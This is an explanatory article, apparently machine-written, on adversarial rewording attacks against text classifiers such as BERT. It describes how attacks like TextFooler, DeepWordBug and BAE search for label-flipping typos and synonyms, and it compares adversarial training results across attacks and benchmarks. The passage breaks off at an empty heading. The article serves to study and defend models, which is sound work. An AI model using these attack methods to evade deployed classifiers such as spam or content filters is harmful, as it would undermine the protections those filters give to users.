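# Weak transfer of robustness training across text attacks and styles of rewording

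## Rewording attacks and how models are trained against them

Adversarial robustness in natural language processing (NLP) is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately changes its input to cause a mistake. Much of the research concerns rewording attacks, which alter a text's spelling, words or sentence structure so that the model changes its answer even though people still take the text to mean the same thing. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang with the first adversarial attack on deep networks for text, in 2017. That attack added distracting sentences to the end of a passage on which a model had to answer questions, rather than rewording the passage. Researchers soon began to train models on attacked texts as a defence. This usually helps against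 the attack that supplied the training texts, but the protection against other attacks is partial and uneven, and researchers do not agree on why.

Most of this work is about text classifiers. A text classifier computes a score for every label in a fixed list, such as positive and negative for a film review, and returns the label with the highest score. Some tasks involve two texts. In textual entailment, for example, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifiers are small by current standards. They include convolutional networks, LSTMs (an older design that processes words in order) and above all BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and its standard version has 110 million parameters.

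*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of the same name, shows a BERT classifier labeling "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the classifier label the sentence negative with 100% confidence, though a person would still read it as praise.

A rewording attack is an automatic search for a text like that one. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions that the new text must meet. If F is the classifier, X the original and X′ the changed text, then F(X′) must differ from F(X), and a similarity score Sim(X′, X) must stay above some threshold ε. The second condition is harder to define for text than for images. An attacker can shift every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but any change to a text is visible, so somebody has to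 decide which changes count as harmless. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the TextAttack library, sorts attacks by the kind of similarity they require. Some require the new text to look nearly the same, a few letters apart, and others require it to mean the same.

### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack into four parts. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, which for a classifier normally means producing any wrong label. The transformation generates possible changes, such as a list of synonyms for each word. Constraints exclude changes that alter the text too much. For example, a replacement may have to be the same part of speech, or a separate model may have to rate the new sentence as similar to the old one. The search method selects which of the remaining changes to try, and in what order.

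Attacks have to search for rewordings because there are too many to try them all. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text with N words and M possible substitutes for each word has (M+1)^N − 1 changed versions. A twenty-word review with four synonyms per word has about 95 trillion.

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, can succeed after searching only a small part of this space. It first ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in the right label falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 neighbours in a word-vector space (where each word is represented by a list of numbers and related words lie close together). It drops any that have a different part of speech or push the whole sentence below the similarity threshold. If any remaining candidates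 flip the label, the attack keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers confidence in the right label and moves to the next word. On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per text and cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It needs only the classifier's scores, which is called black-box access. White-box attacks also use the model's gradients.

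### The attacks in common use

Nine attacks supply most of the evidence on transfer.

- DeepWordBug makes typos. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, swap, replace, delete or insert a letter in the most influential words, so that "artist" becomes "artsit" or "arxist". A classifier with a fixed dictionary has no entry for the result and treats it as an unknown word.
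- The Pruthi attack makes typos only inside a word. As Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton set it out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), it leaves the first and last letters alone, and skips words of fewer than four letters, because people read such scrambled words without much trouble. One well-chosen edit per sentence took a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%.
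- TextBugger mixes typos with word swaps. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, list four character edits, such as a space in the middle of a word or a zero for the letter o, and a fifth edit that replaces the whole word with a neighbour in a vector space, so that "foolish" becomes "silly". The overview table of Morris and colleagues shows only the typos, but the library's code for the attack, TextAttack's *TextBugger*, has the word swap as well.
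- TextFooler swaps words for neighbours in a vector space tuned to bring synonyms together. The tuning matters, since ordinary word vectors can place "worst" next to "better".
- PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, order the swaps by combining two numbers: how much the classifier depends on the word, and how far the best synonym lowers the probability of the right label. They also exchange names for other names of the same type.
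- PSO draws on HowNet, a database that, as *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) explains, describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 minimal units of meaning, or sememes. The attack swaps words that share sememes and part of speech. Its initials stand for particle swarm optimization, a search that improves a whole population of candidate texts together.
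- BAE, by Siddhant Garg and Goutham Ramakrishnan, gets its replacements from BERT. BERT's original training consisted partly of filling in hidden ("masked") words, so it can propose words that suit a given gap.
- BERT-Attack works in much the same way, except that Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the original word in view, because a gap in "I like the cat" would suit "dog" just as well. For sentiment tasks they also filter out antonyms, which a masked language model does not separate from synonyms.
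- SCPN rewrites the whole sentence. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to produce a paraphrase with a chosen grammatical form: "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" turns into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". They generate a batch of paraphrases and count the original as broken if at least one of them turns a right answer into a wrong one.

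Morris and colleagues classify six of the nine attacks (DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack) as using the same greedy, word-by-word search. Yoo and Qi compare TextFooler with BAE and show that they also use the same kinds of constraint, differing only in where the replacement words come from. Two different attacks can therefore be closely related or quite dissimilar. TextFooler is presumably close to PWWS, which takes its synonyms from another source. DeepWordBug is less similar to TextFooler, and SCPN is less similar still, since it is the only one of the nine that rearranges the sentence.

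### What the training asks of a model

An ideal classifier would give the same answer to all texts that mean the same thing. Nobody can list all those texts, so every training method uses a substitute, the invariance set S(x), which contains the rewordings of an input x for which the model is trained to give the same answer. For the sentence about the actor, S(x) contains the version with "spotless" if the training attack is TextFooler, or "Perfcet performance by the actor" instead if it is DeepWordBug. The attack's transformation and constraints determine what belongs to S(x), while its search method only affects which members the attack finds.

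A model f is robust at x if it gives the correct answer y on every member of S(x), with x itself counted as a member. Pruthi and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier as the average of this over all texts, which in the present notation is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left( \min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\} \right)$$

The term inside the minimum is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single failure in S(x) makes the text count as zero. An attack searches for such a failure, but an incomplete search can miss one, so the score it gives is an upper bound on the true robustness. Pruthi and colleagues say this of their own two-letter attack, which fixes the most damaging first edit before it looks for a second.

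Adversarial training tries to raise R by putting attacked texts into the training data. Yoo and Qi write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big( L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y) \Big)$$

θ is the model's weights, D is the training data, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A is the attack, which takes a text and returns a reworded version. The first term is ordinary training on the original text, and the second is training on the reworded version. α sets how much the second term counts, and Yoo and Qi set it to 1.

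Because the same label y appears in both terms, the model is trained to give the original and the attacked text the same label. This is reasonable only if the attack has preserved the meaning, which some attacks often fail to do. The formula also includes only one attacked text per original, though S(x) may have trillions of members. That text stands in for the worst member of the set, on the theory that a model that copes with the worst will cope with the rest. How many originals to attack is a practical choice. Yoo and Qi attack 20% of the training data in each pass, and on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, this gave a more robust model than the other shares they tried, including all of it. Morris and colleagues' library trains on clean data for some passes and then replaces the originals with attacked texts, so the first term drops out.

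All of this is text-space training, because the model trains on actual reworded sentences. Its big drawback is that generating those sentences is slow. Yoo and Qi timed TextFooler at 17,268 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews. At that rate, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take about four days. They built a faster attack of the same type, A2T, which ranks words by gradient instead of by deletion and measures similarity with a smaller model. A2T takes about a third of the time.

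Embedding-space training avoids the search altogether. A neural network converts each word into a vector before it does anything else, and the trainer can shift those vectors directly. In its simplest form the method looks for a small shift δ, no larger than some ε, that raises the loss most, and then trains the model to answer correctly in spite of it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left( \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, e(x)+\delta, y) \right)$$

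where e(x) is the list of word vectors for x. Gradients point the way to a damaging δ, so a few extra passes through the network are enough. PGD, FreeLB, SMART and InfoBERT are methods of this family. The invariance set is now a small region around the original vectors, and most points in it correspond to no word at all. Whether invariance there brings invariance to "spotless" is an empirical matter. Yoo and Qi also describe an intermediate family, in which the trainer computes a region large enough to enclose every permitted word substitution and trains the model to give one answer throughout it.

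Text-space methods differ in when they generate their examples. Offline methods generate the changed texts once, before robustness training begins. Iyyer and colleagues did this when they added paraphrases to their training sets. Online methods repeat the attack during training so that it always targets the model's current weaknesses. Image researchers repeat it for every small batch of data. This usually takes too much computation for text, and Yoo and Qi instead repeat the attack once per pass over the data. Repeating the attack does not always help much. Pruthi and colleagues compared adding random typos once with repeated rounds of adversarial typos, using BERT and attacks that swap two neighbouring letters. Accuracy after a single swap was 64.1% with no defence, 68.3% with the random typos and 69.2% with the adversarial rounds.

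### How to measure the result

Papers on these attacks mostly report two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the model still answers correctly after the attack. In an example from TextAttack's documentation, DeepWordBug attacks an LSTM on 200 film reviews. The model misclassifies 43 of them before any attack, so the attack runs on the other 157. It succeeds on 128 and fails on 29. The success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%.

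The attack success rate can fall even when accuracy under attack stays the same. If a hardened version of this model classifies only 120 of the 200 reviews correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeds on 91 of those, the success rate drops to 75.8%. The model still classifies only 29 reviews correctly under attack. A paper that reports only success rates can thus present a loss of ordinary accuracy as a gain in robustness. Papers also use different denominators. Counting the first model's 43 original mistakes as successful attacks would raise its success rate to 85.5%.

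Robustness can be tested on a fixed set of texts that fooled some other model, or with a fresh attack that searches for texts that fool the model under test. The fixed test takes little compute and lets everyone compare scores on identical inputs, but it is usually milder because its texts weren't chosen to exploit the new model's weak spots. Yoo and Qi ran both tests on a BERT model trained with A2T to resist attacks. The model correctly classified 94% of stored IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool an ordinary BERT, but a fresh TextFooler search still succeeded on 66% of its attempts.

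### The question of transfer

Many papers that introduced an attack also trained a model on its output and reported that the attack then worked less well. Yoo and Qi reasonably call this "hardly surprising", since the model was trained to resist the inputs in S(x). The training objective covers nothing outside S(x), so if one attack supplies S(x), it is unclear how well the model will resist another.

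Researchers have offered three explanations for weak transfer. First, models may learn attack artifacts, the regular marks that an attack leaves on its texts, such as unusually rare words, and rely on these instead of the meaning. More texts from the same attack would then only strengthen this reliance. Second, models may learn an invariance that is real but narrow because S(x) covered too few kinds of rewording, in which case a wider set would fix much of the problem. Third, the model's architecture and pretraining may limit what any choice of S(x) can achieve.

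## Testing hardened models on attacks they were not trained on

Li and colleagues tested a hardened model only on the attack it was trained on, as is usual. They fine-tuned BERT on texts that BERT-Attack had altered, using MNLI, an entailment dataset whose sentences come from speech, fiction and government reports. Accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%. In a similar experiment that they called preliminary, Jin and colleagues used TextFooler. Accuracy under the attack rose, and TextFooler had to change a larger share of the words.

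A model could make gains like these by relying more on meaning, or merely by getting used to the output of one attack. To tell which, researchers need a cross-attack test, which uses a different attack from the one the model was hardened against. Yoo and Qi complained in 2021 that hardly anyone ran such tests on models trained with reworded text. They listed five papers that had retrained a model and shown only that it resisted the same attack better, and cited general guidance on robustness research that recommends testing a defence with different attacks.

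### The TextAttack grid

Morris and colleagues had published a small cross-attack test a year earlier to demonstrate their library. They used the library's default LSTM and 3,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained one copy of the model on clean text only, two on DeepWordBug's typos for 20 and 75 passes over the data, and a fourth on TextFooler's word swaps for 20 passes. They then tested each copy against five attacks. Four are among the nine described earlier, and the fifth, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to choose which words to swap. The figures are accuracy under attack, in percent.

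| Training | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Pruthi | HotFlip | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 77.3 | 23.5 | 2.2 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 25.5 |
| DeepWordBug, 20 passes | 76.4 | 35.1 | 4.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 27.6 |
| DeepWordBug, 75 passes | 73.2 | 44.7 | 13.4 | 58.3 | 66.9 | 32.8 |
| TextFooler, 20 passes | 61.9 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 39.4 |

After 75 passes of DeepWordBug training, accuracy under DeepWordBug had nearly doubled. Some of the protection carried over to TextFooler and BAE, although neither introduces typos. Yet accuracy under Pruthi, the only other typo attack in the grid, barely changed (58.3% against 59.0%).

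Training on TextFooler attacks improved robustness to DeepWordBug and BAE. Oddly, 20 passes of this training helped more against DeepWordBug than 20 passes of training on DeepWordBug's own typos. But accuracy fell under Pruthi and HotFlip, and it fell from 77.3% to 61.9% on clean text.

The loss of clean accuracy accounts for both of those falls. The Pruthi attack takes 18.3 points off the ordinary model's accuracy and only 9.3 off the TextFooler-trained model's, but the second model starts 15.4 points lower. Pruthi's success rate drops from 23.7% of correctly classified texts to 15.0%. Success rates alone would therefore make TextFooler training look protective against every attack in the grid, although the model now misclassifies more texts under Pruthi than it did before. The lower success rate may not reflect much robustness either. If the model mainly stopped classifying the harder texts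 correctly, the texts it still gets right were already the hardest to break.

Typo training most likely did so little against a second typo attack because the two attacks permit different amounts of change. By default, TextAttack's code for the Pruthi attack alters one word per text. Its code for DeepWordBug sets no limit on the number of words and allows a total edit distance of 30, roughly 30 single-letter changes, which is enough to put a typo into most words of a film-review sentence.

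Pruthi and colleagues point out that a word-level LSTM treats most misspellings as the same unknown word. Both attacks therefore work mainly by deleting words, and they differ in how many they can delete. Morris and colleagues report that DeepWordBug altered an average of 17.1% of the words when attacking the library's own SST-2 LSTM, which would be three or four words in a twenty-word sentence. The number of altered words matters a great deal, since Pruthi and colleagues' word-level LSTM scored 79.2% on clean sentences, 58.6% after one adversarial edit and 40.2% after two.

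DeepWordBug training would then teach the LSTM to classify sentences that are missing several important words. When one word was removed from sentences the ordinary LSTM had classified correctly, it still got about three-quarters of them right. Many of the rest probably depend on a single word. If "Perfect performance by the actor" loses its first word, the remaining words don't show that the review is favourable, and training on typos cannot restore the missing one. This is an inference from the design of the attacks, and nobody tested it on this grid.

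The results depend more clearly on how much an attack may change than on what kind of change it makes. DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BAE can change any number of words, and every hardened model in the grid did better than the ordinary one against all three. Pruthi can change one word and HotFlip two, and no training raised accuracy under either by more than 2.3 points. But attacks with tighter limits also do less damage to the ordinary model, so there was less to gain. TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing its ready-made attacks directly for a related reason. Their constraints differ, so a higher success rate may come from looser limits rather than a better method.

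The grid is also weak evidence because it covers only one small model and one small training set, with a single figure in each cell and no error ranges. The ordinary model stopped training early, so the effect of 75 passes over clean text alone is unknown.

### A2T and its language-model variant

Yoo and Qi's own test was much larger. They hardened BERT and RoBERTa with A2T, their faster attack related to TextFooler, on four datasets: IMDB (long film reviews), MR (single-sentence film reviews), Yelp (business reviews) and SNLI (entailment). They trained each model for one pass on clean text and three passes on clean and attacked text together. They ran all training with three random seeds and attacked 1,000 test texts. A2T training barely lowered clean accuracy. BERT's rose slightly on the three review datasets and fell from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI, so the attack success rates here don't come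 with a loss of clean accuracy like the one in the TextAttack grid.

The cross-attack test used a variant of A2T called A2T-MLM. A2T takes replacement words from a word-vector space, as TextFooler does, while the variant takes them from BERT's predictions for a hidden word, as BAE does. The two are otherwise nearly identical. In the code for TextAttack's *A2T*, both consider up to 20 candidates per word, change at most a tenth of the words (or up to four in short texts) and require a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. The variant drops the check that each new word is close to the old one in vector space, so some of its swaps change the meaning.

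The table gives both attacks' success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

| Dataset | A2T (used in training) | A2T-MLM (not used) | Ratio of the two cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% to 12.7% (cut of 70.4%) | 76.6% to 61.7% (cut of 19.5%) | 0.28 |
| MR | 20.9% to 13.2% (cut of 36.8%) | 37.7% to 33.2% (cut of 11.9%) | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 25.4% to 11.5% (cut of 54.7%) | 47.1% to 42.5% (cut of 9.8%) | 0.18 |
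| SNLI | 53.3% to 15.6% (cut of 70.7%) | 77.9% to 76.7% (cut of 1.5%) | 0.02 |

The ratio in the last column, which Yoo and Qi do not report, is the percentage cut in the variant's success divided by the percentage cut in A2T's. A value of 1 would mean the protection carried over in full.

The ratio is hard to interpret because the variant's success rate starts much closer to its maximum. An attack that has many ways to fool a model on the same text can still succeed even if training removes most of them, so training might remove much of the weakness without changing the success rate much. The ratio also depends on the unit. In percentage points instead of percent, it is 0.49 on IMDB (14.9 points against 30.2) and 0.58 on MR. On SNLI it is near zero in both units.

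A model that trained on the variant itself is a better yardstick, since it faces the same attack from the same starting point. Direct training cut the variant's success against BERT by 36.9% on IMDB, 34.5% on MR, 40.8% on Yelp and 52.4% on SNLI. A2T training thus achieved about half as much as direct training on IMDB, a third on MR, a quarter on Yelp and 3% on SNLI. A ceiling can't explain the SNLI result, because the variant's success rate on that dataset could clearly fall by half. (Direct training did have a price there: clean accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 87.9%.)

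In the opposite direction, BERT trained on the variant and then attacked with A2T got 16% to 32% of the benefit of training on A2T itself. RoBERTa did considerably better on two datasets. Training it on the variant cut A2T's success by 43.1% on IMDB and 34.7% on Yelp, compared with 63.8% and 61.8% for training on A2T. These are the best cases of transfer between the two attacks. BERT did poorly with the same attacks and data, so the amount of transfer depends partly on the model.

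### Rewording without an attack

Models may gain part of this protection without training on attacked texts. Yoo and Qi also trained models on back-translations, made by translating the training texts into German and back into English. This rewords a text without searching for the model's mistakes. They used about as many back-translations as attacked texts, so the comparison is fair.

| Cut in A2T's success against BERT | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
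|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A2T-MLM | 19.6% | 9.6% | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| After training on back-translations | 22.8% | 8.1% | 5.5% | 9.4% |

Except on Yelp, training on a different attack was hardly better than training on ordinary paraphrases. Adversarial training looks more useful when the training and test attacks are swapped. A2T training cut the variant's success by 19.5% on IMDB, 11.9% on MR and 9.8% on Yelp, while training on back-translations cut it by 10.2%, 3.7% and 0.6%. Neither had much effect on SNLI.

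Another baseline, SSMBA, corrupts a text and has a language model reconstruct it. For BERT on IMDB, it cut A2T's success by 31.2% and the variant's by 22.2%, in both cases more than training on the other attack did. But SSMBA was not reliable, since both attacks succeeded more often against RoBERTa on MR after SSMBA training than before. A2T training transfers best on IMDB, but extra rewordings of almost any sort also helped there, so some of the apparent transfer from an attack may simply be the effect of more varied training text.

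### Published attacks on the same models

Yoo and Qi then tested the models on four attacks designed by other researchers. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, in percent, against ordinary BERT, A2T-trained BERT, and BERT trained on the variant, in that order.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 / 66.0 / 88.2 | 91.6 / 90.6 / 89.0 | 55.9 / 57.9 / 67.7 | 97.5 / 92.2 / 94.1 |
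| BAE | 60.5 / 46.7 / 52.4 | 52.6 / 51.5 / 43.8 | 37.8 / 34.4 / 31.3 | 76.7 / 75.9 / 60.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 / 70.9 / 87.1 | 82.1 / 80.4 / 81.3 | 67.9 / 65.4 / 72.2 | 98.5 / 97.5 / 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 / 16.5 / 29.9 | 81.6 / 73.2 / 75.4 | 40.3 / 26.4 / 34.4 | 92.1 / 89.1 / 89.7 |

A2T training helped against all four attacks on IMDB. On MR it made little difference except against PSO. TextFooler's success rate there fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%, which could easily be chance with 1,000 sampled texts. The MR result fits poorly with the idea that training protects against a type of rewording, because A2T and TextFooler take their replacements from the same kind of vector space. However, A2T has stricter limits. It requires a word similarity of at least 0.8, whereas TextFooler allows 0.5, uses 50 candidates instead of 20 and has no cap on the number of words changed. A2T training evidently made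 BERT more stable under close synonyms on MR (A2T's own success fell by 36.8%), but TextFooler could use more distant replacements. As with the two typo attacks, training on the same kind of change was not enough for protection when the second attack had looser limits.

The source of the replacement words also matters. Training on the variant was much more effective than A2T training against BAE, which like the variant gets its words from BERT, on MR, Yelp and SNLI. But on Yelp the same training made BERT more vulnerable to two other attacks, which a test against BAE alone would not have shown: TextFooler's success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.7%, and that of PWWS from 67.9% to 72.2%.

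The SNLI figures are hard to interpret because the attacks succeeded almost every time before hardening. TextFooler's failure rate roughly tripled, from 2.5% to 7.8%, but its success rate fell only from 97.5% to 92.2%, so the model remains almost defenceless in practice.

The most impressive case is PSO on IMDB, where the attack's success rate fell by 62%, from 43.8% to 16.5%. Yoo and Qi found this especially surprising because PSO takes its substitutes from HowNet rather than from word vectors. However, when Morris and colleagues ran PSO against an ordinary BERT on 100 IMDB reviews, it succeeded every time, which suggests that Yoo and Qi's run of the attack was much weaker. If their search ran out of attempts before it found a damaging text, part of the fall would mean only that such texts had become harder to find, and a longer search might still find them.

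Yoo and Qi conclude that transfer works. They report that both kinds of training lower the success of all four published attacks "in all but five cases". Two models, two training attacks, four datasets and four test attacks make 64 cases, and the success rate did fall in 59 of them. If training on one attack gave no protection against others, rises and falls should be about equally common, so the result is good evidence that hardened models gain some protection against attacks they were not trained on. The gains against PWWS and PSO also show that this protection can extend to synonyms from other databases.

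But counting falls treats a 1% cut the same as a 60% cut. In 20 of the 59 cases, the success rate fell by less than 5% of its original value. It fell by more than 20% in only 14 cases, seven of which involved PSO. Apart from PSO on IMDB, every published attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of its attempts against A2T-trained BERT, and TextFooler succeeded on more than half on every dataset. In these tables, robustness transfers frequently, but the gain is often small and varies widely with the dataset and the attack.

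These results also support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract of Yoo's master's thesis, *Towards Improving Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models* (2021), that adversarial training can "defend the model against other types of attacks". The attacks in Yoo and Qi's tables all replace whole words, and none makes typos or rearranges a sentence. In their paper, Yoo and Qi more carefully refer to other word substitution attacks.

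### Stored texts and fresh searches

A2T's best results come from the fixed test, which uses stored texts that had fooled ordinary BERT. The A2T-trained model correctly classified 94% of the IMDB texts produced by TextFooler, 89.1% of those by PWWS and 78.4% of those by BAE. Fresh attacks fooled it far more often, as the table above shows.

Ordinary BERT scores 0% on the fixed test only because Yoo and Qi selected texts that it got wrong. A different model may get many of them right even without hardening. Li and colleagues measured this effect for BERT-Attack with an LSTM and two sizes of BERT, none of them hardened. When the attack targeted one of these models, the others still classified between 71% and 87% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly. On MNLI, with another entailment model in place of the LSTM, the range was 43% to 60%. A2T-trained BERT did no better than this on the stored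 SNLI texts, scoring between 40% and 56%. The comparison is rough because the attacks and datasets differ, but it suggests that the proper baseline for a fixed test is well above zero. An ordinary BERT trained from another random seed would provide such a baseline.

Yoo and Qi also found evidence for transfer in BERT's internal representations. BERT condenses each text into a single vector before it assigns a label. For all six attacks they examined, the vectors of the original and the altered text were closer together in A2T-trained BERT than in ordinary BERT, which fits the view that the model had learned to treat rewordings alike. However, they measured this on the same stored texts, so it does not show whether the same holds for texts that a fresh search would find.

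More recent work has found much stronger transfer between some attacks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compared a BERT spam filter hardened against only a few attacks with one hardened against the full set. On five unseen attacks of the same class as its training attacks, the first filter came within 2.3 points of the second. The gap was 4.0 points for an attack that reorders the text and 19.8 points for homoglyphs, which replace letters with look-alike characters. The paper calls this generalization "class-bounded", which fits the spam results but not the TextAttack grid, where DeepWordBug training helped more against TextFooler's synonyms than against another attack's typos.

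## The AdvGLUE benchmark and the robust training methods it tested

Most of the hardened models discussed so far trained on actual rewordings, which are slow to generate. Embedding-space training is much faster, and if it protected a model against rewording in general, nobody would have to choose a training attack. The broadest early test of this idea is AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. They ran ten models, four of them with robust training, on texts collected from 14 attacks. Newer models have long since passed the scores, but few other studies test these training methods against so many attacks.

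### From 14 attacks to 4,978 texts

GLUE is a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, and AdvGLUE uses five of them. SST-2 tests sentiment classification, and MNLI and RTE test entailment. In QQP the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Five of the attacks change words: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PSO and CompAttack, a white-box attack that combines the kinds of change the other four make. Another five work on whole sentences. SCPN paraphrases the sentence, T3 alters a network's internal representation of it and generates new text from that, and AdvFever rewrites it using fixed templates. The other two sentence-level attacks add distractions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true".

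The last four sources are test items written by people, and most are not rewordings. One CheckList item is "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." A classifier that labels this negative makes an error on a new sentence, rather than changing its answer after someone rewords an old one.

Wang and colleagues took their original texts from GLUE's development sets and attacked three models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three. They also dropped word-level texts with more than 15% of the words changed, and kept the sentence-level texts most similar to their originals. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, and the team kept it if at least four chose the original label. The team did not apply these checks to the distractions and the human-written items, because it already considered them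 valid. The final test set has 4,978 items and is not public, so developers have to submit their models for scoring.

Very few of the automatic texts survived. The table shows the results for word-level texts that had fooled their target model, averaged over the five tasks.

| Outcome | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Did not fool the other two models | 54.6% |
| Changed too many words | 25.9% |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 7.7% |
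| Annotators agreed on a different label | 4.6% |
| Kept | 7.2% |

Annotators rejected only about 12% of the texts, so the paper's abstract is misleading when it states that around 90% of the attacks' examples either change the meaning or mislead people as well as models. More than half were dropped because they did not transfer between models. This is not a defect in a rewording, since a text that changes BERT's prediction but not RoBERTa's may still be a good paraphrase.

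About a fifth of the texts reached the annotators, who rejected 63% of them. That rate may overstate how often annotators would reject the attacks' output in general, since a text whose meaning has changed is likely to "fool" all three models and so pass the transfer filter. But the limit on changed words had already removed many of the worst texts, which would have lowered the rate.

### SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT

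All three robust training methods in the test start from a pretrained model and change how it learns the task. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, wanted above all to stop large models from overfitting small datasets. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left( L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(p_\theta(e(x)+\delta),\, p_\theta(e(x))\big) \right)$$

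Here p_θ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels, ℓ measures how much two such lists differ, and e(x) is again the list of word vectors. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term does not include the correct label y, so it penalizes the model only for changing its predictions when its input moves slightly.

In practice, the trainer adds a little random noise to the word vectors and computes which direction would increase the disagreement most. It moves the vectors one step in that direction, cuts the shift back to the permitted size and penalizes the model for the disagreement that remains. A second component of SMART penalizes any update that moves the model's predictions far from those of a running average of its recent versions, which is meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

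Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001 for each coordinate of a word vector. That is surely far less than the distance between "perfect" and "spotless", so training never moves the vector for one word as far as the other, and any protection against synonyms has to come from a general smoothing of the model.

FreeLB uses the correct label throughout. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, built it on PGD, which takes several gradient steps to find a damaging shift and then trains the model on the last one only. Each step requires a full pass through the network, and that pass can supply the gradients for the model's weights at almost no extra cost. PGD throws these away. FreeLB starts from a random shift δ₀ and takes K steps. It collects the weight gradients at each of the K shifts along the way and applies their average in a single update. The model thus trains on every stage of the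 search:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left( \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L(\theta, e(x)+\delta_t, y) \right)$$

The aim was again better accuracy on ordinary text, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly set the security benefits aside. They nevertheless called their embedding-space adversary "strictly stronger" than a text-based one, since it can move a word vector to places where no word lies. This is true of an adversary that may move the vectors any distance. Theirs must keep the shift small, and a synonym whose vector lies outside the permitted region is open to TextFooler but not to FreeLB. (A later variant, FreeLB++, removes the limit.)

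Robustness was the main purpose of the third method. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, a team with the same lead author as AdvGLUE, worked with mutual information. The mutual information I(A;B) is the amount that knowing A reveals about B. Their objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\Big( I(T;Y) \;-\; \beta n \sum_{i} I(T_i;X_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{k\in G} I(Z;T_k) \Big)$$

where X_i is the i-th of n words, T_i its vector, T all the vectors together, Y the label, Z the vector for the whole sentence and G a set of selected words. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

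The first term corresponds to ordinary training. The second makes each word's vector carry less information about which word stood there, so that swapping the word should change less. The third ties the sentence vector to the "anchored" words in G, which the trainer selects by measuring how much the loss changes when each word's vector shifts. It discards the words with the largest changes as easy to attack and those with the smallest as uninformative (punctuation, for example), typically keeping the words between the 50th and 80th percentiles. Mutual information is too hard to compute exactly here, so the method uses estimates that bound it. InfoBERT works with ordinary training or on top of FreeLB.

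The InfoBERT experiments included a test on a fixed set of texts, made by running TextFooler on 1,000 SNLI examples against an ordinary RoBERTa. That RoBERTa scored 19.4% on these texts, while FreeLB training raised the score to 41.2% and InfoBERT alone raised it to 42.5%. But an ordinary BERT, with no robust training and lower clean accuracy, scored 44.9%. Most of the gain may therefore come from not being the model that was attacked. On texts made against BERT, where the ordinary RoBERTa also had this advantage, RoBERTa improved only from 56.6% to 60.4% with FreeLB and to 59.8% with InfoBERT.

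### Scores on the benchmark

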